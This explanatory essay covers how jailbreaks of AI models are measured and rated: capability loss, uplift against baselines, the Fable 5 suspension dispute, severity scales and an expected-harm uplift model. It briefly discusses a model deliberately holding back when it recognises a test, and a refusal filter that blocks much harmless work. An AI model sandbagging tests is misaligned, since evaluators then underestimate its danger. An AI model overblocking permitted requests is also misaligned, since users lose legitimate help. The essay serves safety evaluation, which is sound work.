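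AISI published the protocol in July 2025 because its teams had been using inconsistent methods, which made their results hard to compare. It requires researchers to establish a baseline, decide in advance how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot study. They have to keep test material from leaking into the development of their methods, and look for gross failures, such as the model being unable to operate a tool. They also report techniques that didn't help, so colleagues don't waste time on them.

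To measure capability loss, testers should give the model the same tools and the same time with and without the jailbreak. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of the difference in resources, which can be large. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% at ordinary effort without a jailbreak. With one, it scored 68.8% at ordinary effort and 76.5% at maximum effort. An attacker willing to pay for more computation could therefore recover most of the capability lost to the average jailbreak.

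For the same reason, a jailbroken model may be able to do more than a low score suggests. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. Testers can learn more by raising the budget in steps and recording the score at each step, as they do with the hours spent getting past the safeguards.

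How far a test should go and who should run it both depend on which users it represents, because malicious users differ in computing resources, skill and knowledge, as AISI notes. Whether those users could act on the model's answers is a separate question.

### Counting on the loss in a safety case

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a frontier model much worse. In the invented example, where the test team got 30 answers, this advice means the developer should count all 30 unless it has measured how much those jailbreaks degrade that model's answers on those tasks. It shouldn't count them as 15 answers' worth of help by assuming that jailbreaks halve their quality.

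The evidence for this advice is stronger than the evidence for the general trend behind it. One effective attack with a loss of about 2% is enough to make a standard discount unsafe, regardless of the losses from the other 27. The claim that the loss shrinks as models become more capable rests on a single developer's models. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend across three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, though they used different attacks and older models. Anthropic's result is somewhat more credible because the company published it even though it makes its own products harder to defend.

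Multiple-choice questions are another weakness. AISI has pointed out that models can reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones, which doesn't help a user who has no list of options. Guessing also hides part of the loss. WMDP Bio offers four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of 33% measured from zero, or 47% measured from 25%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the same correction only raises the loss from 2.3% to 3.2%, so the strongest model still keeps nearly all of its knowledge. The questions were also harmless, and Zhu and colleagues had to assume that the losses would be similar for dangerous ones.

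All of these measurements would be too low if the model held back because it recognised a test. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and to report any sign that the model recognised the test. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and evaluators don't yet have a reliable way to measure that.

The effect of holding back depends on when the model does it. Suppose its true scores are 80% without a jailbreak and 72% with one, a loss of 10%. If it always hides a quarter of its ability, testers will measure 60% and 54%. The loss will still be 10%, but both scores will understate the danger. If it holds back only when an obvious attack makes the request look like a test, testers will measure 80% and 54%. They will report a loss of about a third, most of which would disappear for an attacker whose request didn't look like a test.

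## Comparing the result with what people can already get

A jailbroken model can keep nearly all of its ability and still give an attacker nothing new. The jailbreak adds to the danger only if it gives the attacker help they couldn't already get.

If *B* stands for all the sources in the baseline, such as search engines and other models, the uplift that system *S* gives to person *p* is

*U(p) = f(p, S and B) − f(p, B)*.

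In the invented example, the test team got 30 of 100 harmful requests fulfilled. Suppose a second team of equal skill works without the tested model and gets 24 fulfilled, 22 of which the first team also got. Someone with both the model and the other sources could then get 32 fulfilled, so the model adds 8. Subtracting 24 from 30 would give only 6, because it also subtracts the two requests that only the other sources could fulfil.

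Counting requests also leaves out the time saved. If the second team needed a month to get the same answers that the first team got in an afternoon, the model gave substantial uplift.

A strong test team's result with the model is an upper limit on what weaker users can get, but weaker users may gain more from the model than the team does. Experts might get 32 requests fulfilled with the model and 24 without it, an uplift of 8. Novices, who can do less on their own, might get 15 with it and 2 without, an uplift of 13. A developer that only compares experts with and without the model could therefore report a small uplift for a model that helps novices a great deal. Subtracting the novices' baseline from the experts' result gives a safe upper limit on the novices' uplift, which here is 32 − 2 = 30.

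### Running the comparison

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), choosing a baseline is still an open question, and common practices across the industry might help. A reasonable baseline would include at least search engines, the best models whose files are public, and older models that people can still use online. The models whose files are public are the most dependable part of the baseline because nobody can withdraw them.

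Older hosted models have safeguards too, and the testers should be free to attack them, since a real attacker would look for the weakest ones. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in two of the four models it compared, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the security of the whole field depends on its weakest models.

Testers should use the same tasks, hours, tools and number of tries for each source. Different people should work with each source, because someone who has solved a task already knows the answer. If testers spend 80 hours on a jailbreak and then type each question into a search engine once, the uplift will look far too large.

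Hindsight causes the opposite error, which is to overrate weaker models. Finding an unknown flaw in a large program is hard, but confirming it is much easier once somebody has pointed to the right part of the code. A weaker model that finds the flaw with that help hasn't matched the stronger one. Neither has a model that lists 500 suspected flaws of which one is real, since an expert would still have to sort through them.

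### The Fable 5 suspension

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about such a comparison. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker soon claimed publicly to have broken the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The government acted on a different finding, from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic said these researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

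Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the next two days from sources on both sides. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reason given was a "national security threat", with no further details.

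At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

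#### The administration's case

People familiar with the matter told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

An official also said the government had singled out Anthropic because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, so it didn't consider the others a threat. The official said a model at that level should go through the administration first so that the national security agencies could prepare. This argument is stronger than it may look, because it doesn't depend on the particular flaws Amazon found. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a gap in Fable's protections might give users access to abilities that no other public model had.

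The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company was overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source said the government would not have stepped in if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic told officials on the Friday that other models could do the same, but it didn't publish its comparison until more than two weeks later, so officials at the time had to either trust the company's claim or assume the worst.

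#### Amazon's position

In its statement to Axios, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the report. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on possible security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that officials approached Amazon, but Axios's sources said Amazon made the call. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about advanced models in general. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

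#### Anthropic's case and the outside views

ITPro reported that Anthropic at first described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic wrote that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

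If the tests were fair, this is strong evidence that the help Amazon obtained added little to the baseline. But Anthropic doesn't say in its post how many tries each model had, how many false alarms each raised, or whether testers told the models where to look. The post also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. On harder targets, the same bypass might have let Fable 5 find flaws that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

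Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had used the model as ordinary defenders would. She is an independent expert, but Anthropic gave her the report. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity "remains contested".

Most of the important claims come from a single party:

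| Claim | Whose word it rests on | What others add |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws and exploit one | Anthropic | Moussouris read the report and confirms that they found flaws |
| The bypass reached abilities that threaten national security | Unnamed sources | Moussouris's reading of the report points the other way |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic, from its own tests | Moussouris says all models should be able to help defenders like this |
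| Anthropic refused to act | An official and a source familiar with the government's thinking | Anthropic's source says officials gave it 90 minutes and no details |
| A new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Anthropic says government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong |

The government testers in the last row work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says CAISI confirmed the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general verdict to CAISI.

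On this evidence, Anthropic's account of the finding itself is more convincing, because Anthropic names the models it tested and the one outside expert who commented on the report broadly agrees. The evidence doesn't settle whether the bypass could have led to more.

### How a safety margin produces minor jailbreaks

Anthropic called the Amazon finding minor because of the way it sets its filters. It has to choose how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it. In an invented example, users send 1,000 security requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A lenient filter blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones. A strict filter blocks 99 dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones. The 180 additional harmless requests are the safety margin, which the strict filter blocks in order to stop nine more dangerous ones.

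The strict filter is safer, but a tester who gets past it is less likely to have found anything dangerous. About 82% of the requests the lenient filter blocks are dangerous (90 of 110), compared with 33% for the strict one (99 of 299). The requests that look least suspicious are probably also the easiest to get through, so the dangerous share of successful jailbreaks could be even lower.

A count of jailbreaks can therefore make a cautious developer look careless, because a developer that blocks no harmless requests will never have a jailbreak of this minor kind. If governments treat every bypass as a failure, developers could improve their record by shrinking the margin, which would let through more of the dangerous requests.

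In its post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk tasks that professionals also do, such as developing exploits. It allows many low-risk tasks but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. Ordinary work, such as fixing known flaws, should get through, apart from occasional mistakes.

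Searching for vulnerabilities is low-risk if other widely available models could easily find the flaw, and high-risk otherwise. Anthropic's "minor" label for most of Amazon's findings therefore depends on its comparison with other models. A filter can't sort searches this way in advance, because nobody knows which flaws a program contains until someone has looked, so a wide margin is hard to avoid.

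The label "minor jailbreak" fits the exploit demonstration less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models could write. The company described the demonstration as routine defensive work, and its definition of a minor jailbreak covers some ambiguous behaviour. Even so, "narrow harmful jailbreak" would be a defensible description of this result. None of the accounts describes a universal jailbreak.

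The margin makes the model noticeably less useful for harmless work. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond falls from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals count as failures, which moves it from second place to 94th. The filter that Anthropic added after the suspension, to fix what the company considers a minor jailbreak, also flags ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often.

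### Scales for rating jailbreaks

Asking whether anyone can break a model's safeguards isn't very informative, because the answer is probably always yes. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. But during the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was.

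In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters add up scores on four measures, two for what the attacker gains and two for how easily the attacker can get and use the jailbreak.

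If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, which measures how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 and raters don't need to score the rest. Unreliable output lowers this score, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. If the capability gain is above zero, the total score sets a minimum level, which raters may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to repair the safeguards.

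The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework groups capability gain and capability scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. Each of these four factors gets a score from 0 to 3, and the total leads to a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

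Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling in the Forum's framework. For example, criminals can already pay for attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, so a jailbroken model that does this no better than existing services scores zero. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through its usual policies.

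A jailbroken model gets the maximum capability-gain score of 3 if it is about as capable as it would be without safeguards. This could be confusing for a weak model, which might score 3 and still offer nothing beyond what people can already get. The rating only makes sense if raters check that baseline first. A score of 3 may be common for the strongest models, since Zhu and colleagues found that the best jailbreaks reduced their ability very little.

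CNAS proposes a slightly different set of measures for government use. It includes how dangerous the released help is and how widely the technique could spread, but adds "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or an extended task. Depth would have helped describe the AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked well for single answers but only partly for longer attacks.

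All of these scales give more weight to the jailbreak itself than to where someone uses it. Resilient Cyber objects that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken model that controls a company's systems pose very different risks, even if the technique is the same. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft likewise recommends judging an incident by its consequences. CVSS, a severity scale used in software security, has had this problem for years. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than picking them at random.

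The companies that write the scales also have a conflict of interest, because they make the models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and Tom's Hardware notes that its framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. A body that doesn't sell models would be a more credible owner of the scales. Resilient Cyber suggests OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, but Resilient Cyber's author isn't neutral either, because he helped found OWASP's own scoring project.

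### Fable 5 on the Forum's scale

The scores below are rough estimates of how the Amazon finding would rate if each side's account were true. The administration gave few technical details, so its column contains ranges.

| Measure | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Anthropic's account | Administration's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 0 | 2–3 |
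| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 1–3 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run an automated attack | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 2 | 2 |

The ratings for deployment and discovery are the same because neither side said the technique was difficult. Anthropic told officials that it was relatively simple, to show that it wasn't alarming. But a severity scale rates a simple technique as more severe because more people could use it, so simplicity is reassuring only if what the technique gets the model to produce is harmless.

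Under Anthropic's account, the scores add up to 5 out of 12, but the zero for capability gain overrides the others and removes the finding from the ranking. The finding would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's own draft scale. Under the administration's account, the scores add up to between 7 and 10. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about capability gain, which testers can measure.

An independent team could settle this by testing Fable 5 and the best alternatives on programs with flaws that only the team knows about, some easy to find and some very hard. All would get the same time and tools, and the team would use Amazon's technique on Fable 5's original safeguards. If Fable 5 found only what the others found, Anthropic's figure of zero would be right. If it also found hard flaws that the others missed, the administration would have been right to worry, even though every flaw in Amazon's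 report was easy. Anthropic's published test can't distinguish these possibilities because it used only the flaws that Amazon had already found.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers, argue that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous, and give the shutdown of Fable 5 as an example. They are right in general, because one serious flaw in the right program can do enormous damage. But the shutdown is evidence of how worried the government was, and the government may have been mistaken.

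### The rising baseline

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same help will score lower as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

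The lower score is reasonable for Log4Shell because defenders know about the flaw and have had years to repair it. But people can't repair everything a model might help to attack. If several public models could guide someone through making a biological weapon, one more would add little to the baseline, yet the danger would be greater than when no model could do it. The current scales don't cover biology, and extending them to biology unchanged would hide this problem.

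Small steps can also add up. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to add at most 10 fulfilled requests to what people can already get. The baseline starts at 10, and five releases in a row each add 8. Every release passes, but the public can now get 50 requests fulfilled instead of 10. If *b₀* is the original baseline and *bₙ* is what people can get after *n* releases, the uplifts add up to

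*U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ = bₙ − b₀*.

The rule limits each term on the left and puts no limit on the total.

Developers' own releases raise the baseline of what people can already get. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were its own earlier products. One company's weak safeguards can also make jailbreaks of other companies' models look less serious, since attackers can get the same help from the less protected model.

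There is still a good argument for a moving baseline. If anyone can get the same help from a model whose files are public, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop attackers and deprives defenders of a useful tool. For a decision about one product, the right comparison is with what would remain available without it. But developers of hosted models could repair or withdraw them too, so a regulator considering rules for all developers shouldn't assume those models will stay available as they are.

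A developer can report uplift against two baselines: the tools available today and those available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2023. In the example, the fifth release would score 8 against today's tools and 40 against the fixed-date ones. The score of 8 helps in judging whether withdrawing that release would help. The score of 40 is more useful for deciding whether society needs other protections, such as stronger defences or limits on all models. Raters should also record which tools they used for comparison. Tom's Hardware points out that a zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028, so a score without that record will soon be impossible to interpret.

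## From a test team's effort to the risk from many users

Judging a release requires estimating the danger to the public, which depends on the uplift to each person, how many people attempt serious harm, how long they keep trying, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A test team's records show how many hours it took to get harmful requests past the safeguards, but someone still has to work out whether needing that much effort would stop an attack.

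If a jailbreak takes a minute to find, the safeguards hardly matter. If finding one takes longer than the model's help would save, nobody has a reason to look. For the cases in between, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model", which estimates expected damage per year from the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Expected damage is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as ten deaths. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also argues that limits on misuse risk should be based on expected harm, and that the estimate should account for how the developer releases the model as well as what the model can do.

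### The uplift model

The expected damage per year is

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long people persist, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts.

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant, using *p_none*, and for a world with the safeguarded version, using *p_post*. The difference is the uplift, measured in damage instead of fulfilled requests. To get *p_post*, the developer starts from *p_pre*, the chance of success with the unsafeguarded version, and adds the time that people lose to the safeguards:

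*p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)*.

A novice with the unsafeguarded version makes *Q* requests per unit of time, so *r* requests take *r/Q*. *E(r)* is the additional time it takes to get those *r* requests past the safeguards. For example, at 30 requests a month, 90 requests take three months. If evasion takes another six months, the novice has the same chance of success after nine months with the safeguarded version as after three months with the unsafeguarded one. In this model, safeguards work only by delaying people until they give up.

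The test team supplies only *E(r)*. Capability tests help experts estimate *p_pre* and *Q*, and they have to judge the number of attempts, the damage, people's persistence and the chance of success without the assistant. A developer can therefore spend months measuring evasion effort precisely and still have only a very rough estimate of the risk.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Of these, 60 stop after one month, 30 after three months and 10 after twelve months. The safeguards make everything take three times as long. The table gives each person's chance of success.

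| Time spent | People | No assistant | Unsafeguarded version | Safeguarded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 2.9% |
| **Expected successes per year** | 100 | **0.13** | **1.72** | **0.35** |

The total for the unsafeguarded version, for instance, is 60 × 0.002 + 30 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.72.

The last column follows from the one before it. One month with the safeguarded version is equivalent to a third of a month with the unsafeguarded one, when the chance of success is still zero. Three months with safeguards are equivalent to one without, and twelve are equivalent to four. If the chance of success without safeguards rises in a straight line from 2% at three months to 10% at twelve, it is 2.9% at four months.

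The unsafeguarded version would add 1.59 successes a year to the baseline of 0.13, while the safeguarded version would add 0.22, or about one every four and a half years. If each success did $1 billion of damage, releasing the safeguarded version would cause about $220 million in expected damage a year.

The ten people who persist for a year account for 83% of the expected successes with the safeguarded version. Most attackers give up early and achieve nothing, so the typical attacker's experience would be a poor guide to the total risk.

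Tripling the time is also a demanding standard. Someone who works 160 hours a month and makes 30 requests spends a little over five hours on each, so the safeguards would have to add nearly 11 hours per request. Ben, the invented tester who got 30 requests fulfilled in 80 hours, needed less than three hours for each. If the safeguards added only that much, the total time would grow by half, and the expected successes would be about 1.03. Ben is better at evasion than a novice, so this is a cautious estimate.

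An average evasion time can be misleading too. Suppose half the attackers find a way through without losing any time, while the other half need five times as long. The average is still three times as long, but the expected successes rise from 0.35 to about 0.95, mostly because of the faster half. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat *E(r)* as a range of possible times, each with its own probability.

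### When a jailbreak spreads

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that is easy to use and doesn't make the answers worse, *E(r)* falls to almost nothing for everyone who has it. If all 100 attackers get it, the expected number of successes returns to 1.72, as if the model had no safeguards.

The jailbreak would do most of this damage even if only the ten most persistent attackers found it, bringing the total to 1.06. They are probably also the most likely to find it, since they spend a year looking.

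CNAS distinguishes several stages in the spread of a jailbreak. At first, only one sophisticated team may be able to use it. Later, moderately capable groups may share the method, and eventually someone may publish the technique or even a ready-made prompt. At each stage, more people can evade the safeguards with less effort. Anthropic's draft scale would give few or no points for discoverability at the first stage, so a severity rating made then can be badly out of date by the last.

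Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain in AI Frontiers why some people publish their jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements in their reporting programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks. These agreements can silence researchers indefinitely, so many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Attackers also share skills, and the article cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking.

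### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit some are false but think a developer can adjust all of them to err on the side of caution. In the worked example, much depends on those adjustments.

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. If some attacks are quicker, and each of the 60 people who stop after a month had a 1% chance of success, they would add 0.6 successes a year, more than the 0.35 from everyone else.

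It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. But a capable assistant might lead more people to try. With 150 attempts instead of 100, the safeguarded version would allow 0.52 successes. The baseline would stay at 0.13, because the extra 50 attempts wouldn't have happened without the assistant, so the uplift would rise from 0.22 to 0.39.

An estimate of the expected number of successes can treat attempts as independent even when attackers rely on the same jailbreak. These attackers tend to succeed or fail together, but that doesn't change the expected number as long as each person's chance stays the same. The assumption causes an error when one attacker's discovery improves another's chance, as it does when people share jailbreaks.

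In the model, the assistant affects risk only by reducing the time an attack takes. A real assistant might also encourage people to continue. If ten of the 60 early quitters kept going for a year, the expected number of successes with the safeguarded version would rise from 0.35 to 0.64. Better advice could also make a successful attack more destructive, which would increase *D*.

Another assumption is that safeguards only slow people down, and that they still make the same requests in the same order. In practice, someone who runs into a filter may skip the question or find the answer elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that people can seriously misuse pieces of help that each look harmless by combining them, including with help from other models. It also found that defences that consider a user's requests together show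 promise.

This assumption makes the estimate too low when safeguards are very strong. If evasion made everything take ten times as long, the formula would give about 0.04 successes a year, fewer than the 0.13 without any assistant. But people wouldn't spend a year trying to evade the safeguards if they could do better without the model, so a cautious developer should never let the estimate for the safeguarded version fall below the baseline.

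Finally, novices in the model make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. This makes frequent repairs look very effective, because a jailbreak that works for one day gives only one day's worth of help. However, someone with a working jailbreak could ask all their questions at once and save the answers. Clymer and colleagues advise setting the daily number as high as could be useful at any stage of the attack, but that doesn't fully account for saved answers.

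### How far to trust the numbers

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They believe an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

Comparisons within the model are more reliable than its totals. If the true number of attempts is 10 instead of 100, the safeguarded version allows 0.035 successes a year, and if it is 1,000, the safeguarded version allows 3.5. In both cases, the safeguards prevent about 80% of the successes that would occur without them. A developer can therefore use the model to compare two filters without knowing how many attackers there are. Deciding whether the risk is below a fixed limit is harder, because the answer could change with the number of attempts.

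Better data can narrow some of the uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides misuse into several representative scenarios and links benchmark scores to the inputs of each. For cyberattacks, it calibrates the estimates with public data on real incidents and tests on simulated networks, which is a better basis than expert opinion alone. Calibrating estimates for biological weapons will be harder because there have been few attacks to learn from.

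Until such data exist, a developer should publish the result for low, middle and high values of each uncertain input. If the release is acceptable only with the middle values, the developer hasn't shown that the release is safe.

### One month to respond

Clymer and colleagues also use the model to work out how quickly a developer must react to a universal jailbreak. They simulate a deployment in which novices begin attempts at random times. At some point, the jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely, and they record how the number of successful attacks changes.

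Risk rises to its new level gradually, because attacks take time. In the published run, it crosses the acceptable limit three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore be quick enough. If it couldn't repair the safeguards in that time, it could restrict access to the model.

The simulation assumes that people who are partway through an attack when the jailbreak appears continue from the chance of success they have already reached. In the worked example, someone who has spent six months with the safeguarded version has made as much progress as a user without safeguards makes in two. If they then get the jailbreak and work for another six months, they reach the equivalent of eight months without safeguards, and their chance of success is 6.4%, compared with 2.9% if the safeguards had held.

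In the worked example, each month of such a jailbreak would add about 0.11 expected successes, assuming straight lines between all the points. That is half of what the safeguarded version adds in an ordinary year, so the jailbreak would add noticeable risk even if the response met the deadline. The risk would be higher if publicity attracted new attackers, which the simulation assumes doesn't happen, or if people saved the answers before the repair.

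The three months must also cover the time a developer takes to notice the problem. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. A developer that overlooks such a report may use up most of the three months before its month for repairs begins.

Neither number applies to every product. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary and accept that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The three months come from one set of example inputs. Each developer would have to run the simulation with its own inputs and practise its response before launch to see whether it can meet the deadline.

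### The safety case

The uplift model provides the numbers for the safety case. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm of a certain kind above a set limit. Three other claims support it:

- The assistant can push the risk above the limit only by helping novices with one particular type of attack.
- If the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures, the risk from that type of attack stays below the limit.
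- The safeguards stay in place and remain effective for as long as the model is available.

The second claim needs most of the evidence. The developer has to show that its tests don't underestimate the risk, either now or a month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly fail. It must also be able to fix a dangerous deployment within that month. If the forecast for the next month is always below the limit and every fix takes less than a month, the risk never crosses the limit.

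This reasoning is sound, but several of its supporting claims rest mainly on expert judgement. Experts judge whether the assistant could cause harm in other ways, whether the test requests are realistic, and whether the inputs and assumptions of the uplift model and the simulation are cautious enough. If the same few experts make all these judgements, one shared mistake could affect the whole case.

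The third claim relies partly on the view that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This is too optimistic for a very capable model, as Anthropic's own concern about states stealing Mythos 5 suggests. A thief who published the model's files would give every novice the unsafeguarded version, and the developer couldn't fix it.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the safety case as one of several possible approaches. Another is to make society harder to attack, for example by finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, such measures reduce the damage per success or the chance of success. Halving *D* in the worked example would halve the expected damage with the safeguarded version, as well as the damage from attackers who don't use AI.

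### Why the public can find more than the testers

A test team can be better at finding jailbreaks than any individual user and still find fewer than the public as a whole. Suppose each member of the public who experiments with a model has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month, and each of the developer's 100 testers is 100 times as likely to find one. The team then has about a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak that month. If a million people experiment with the model, they will find about ten, and the chance that they find none is less than one in 20,000.

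Few of those people need to be malicious. Clymer and colleagues point out that curious users may find and share jailbreaks useful to attackers.

The public also has more time. A weakness that takes a year of occasional attempts to discover won't appear in an eight-week test. People can build on one another's work, too, so one user may publish a method that only partly works and another may complete it months later.

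Attack tools also improve after a test ends. According to CNAS, Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak in January 2026. In February AISI developed a stronger automated attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The January testing couldn't have covered the new attack, but the results don't show how much difference that attack made, because they come from different companies' products.

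Developers can use automated searches to make up for some of the public's advantage. OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Still, by August 2026 someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers.

OpenAI argues that severe harm takes more than one success, because an attacker has to complete a chain of steps and the safeguards put barriers along the way. This is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as a disaster, but the argument is weaker if the same jailbreak works at every step. If an attacker has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent barriers, the chance of passing all five is about 0.03%. If one jailbreak gets past either all five or none, the chance is still 20%.

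### Forecasting from a small sample

The effect of more attempts is the easiest of these differences to estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of queries to predict what a model will do when it receives many more.

A model can respond differently to the same query each time, so a query that fails in one test might succeed once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of success its elicitation probability. They focus on the highest probabilities because a few unusually effective queries often account for much of the risk.

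If only one query in *n* has an elicitation probability above *h(n)*, then *h(n)* is roughly the highest probability to expect in a sample of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows the pattern

*−ln h(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ*,

where *C* and *k* are positive numbers that depend on the model and the kind of query. As *n* grows, the right side gets smaller, so the highest probability rises. The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, *−ln(−ln p)*. For the highest scores, the relationship with the logarithm of *n* should be close to a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

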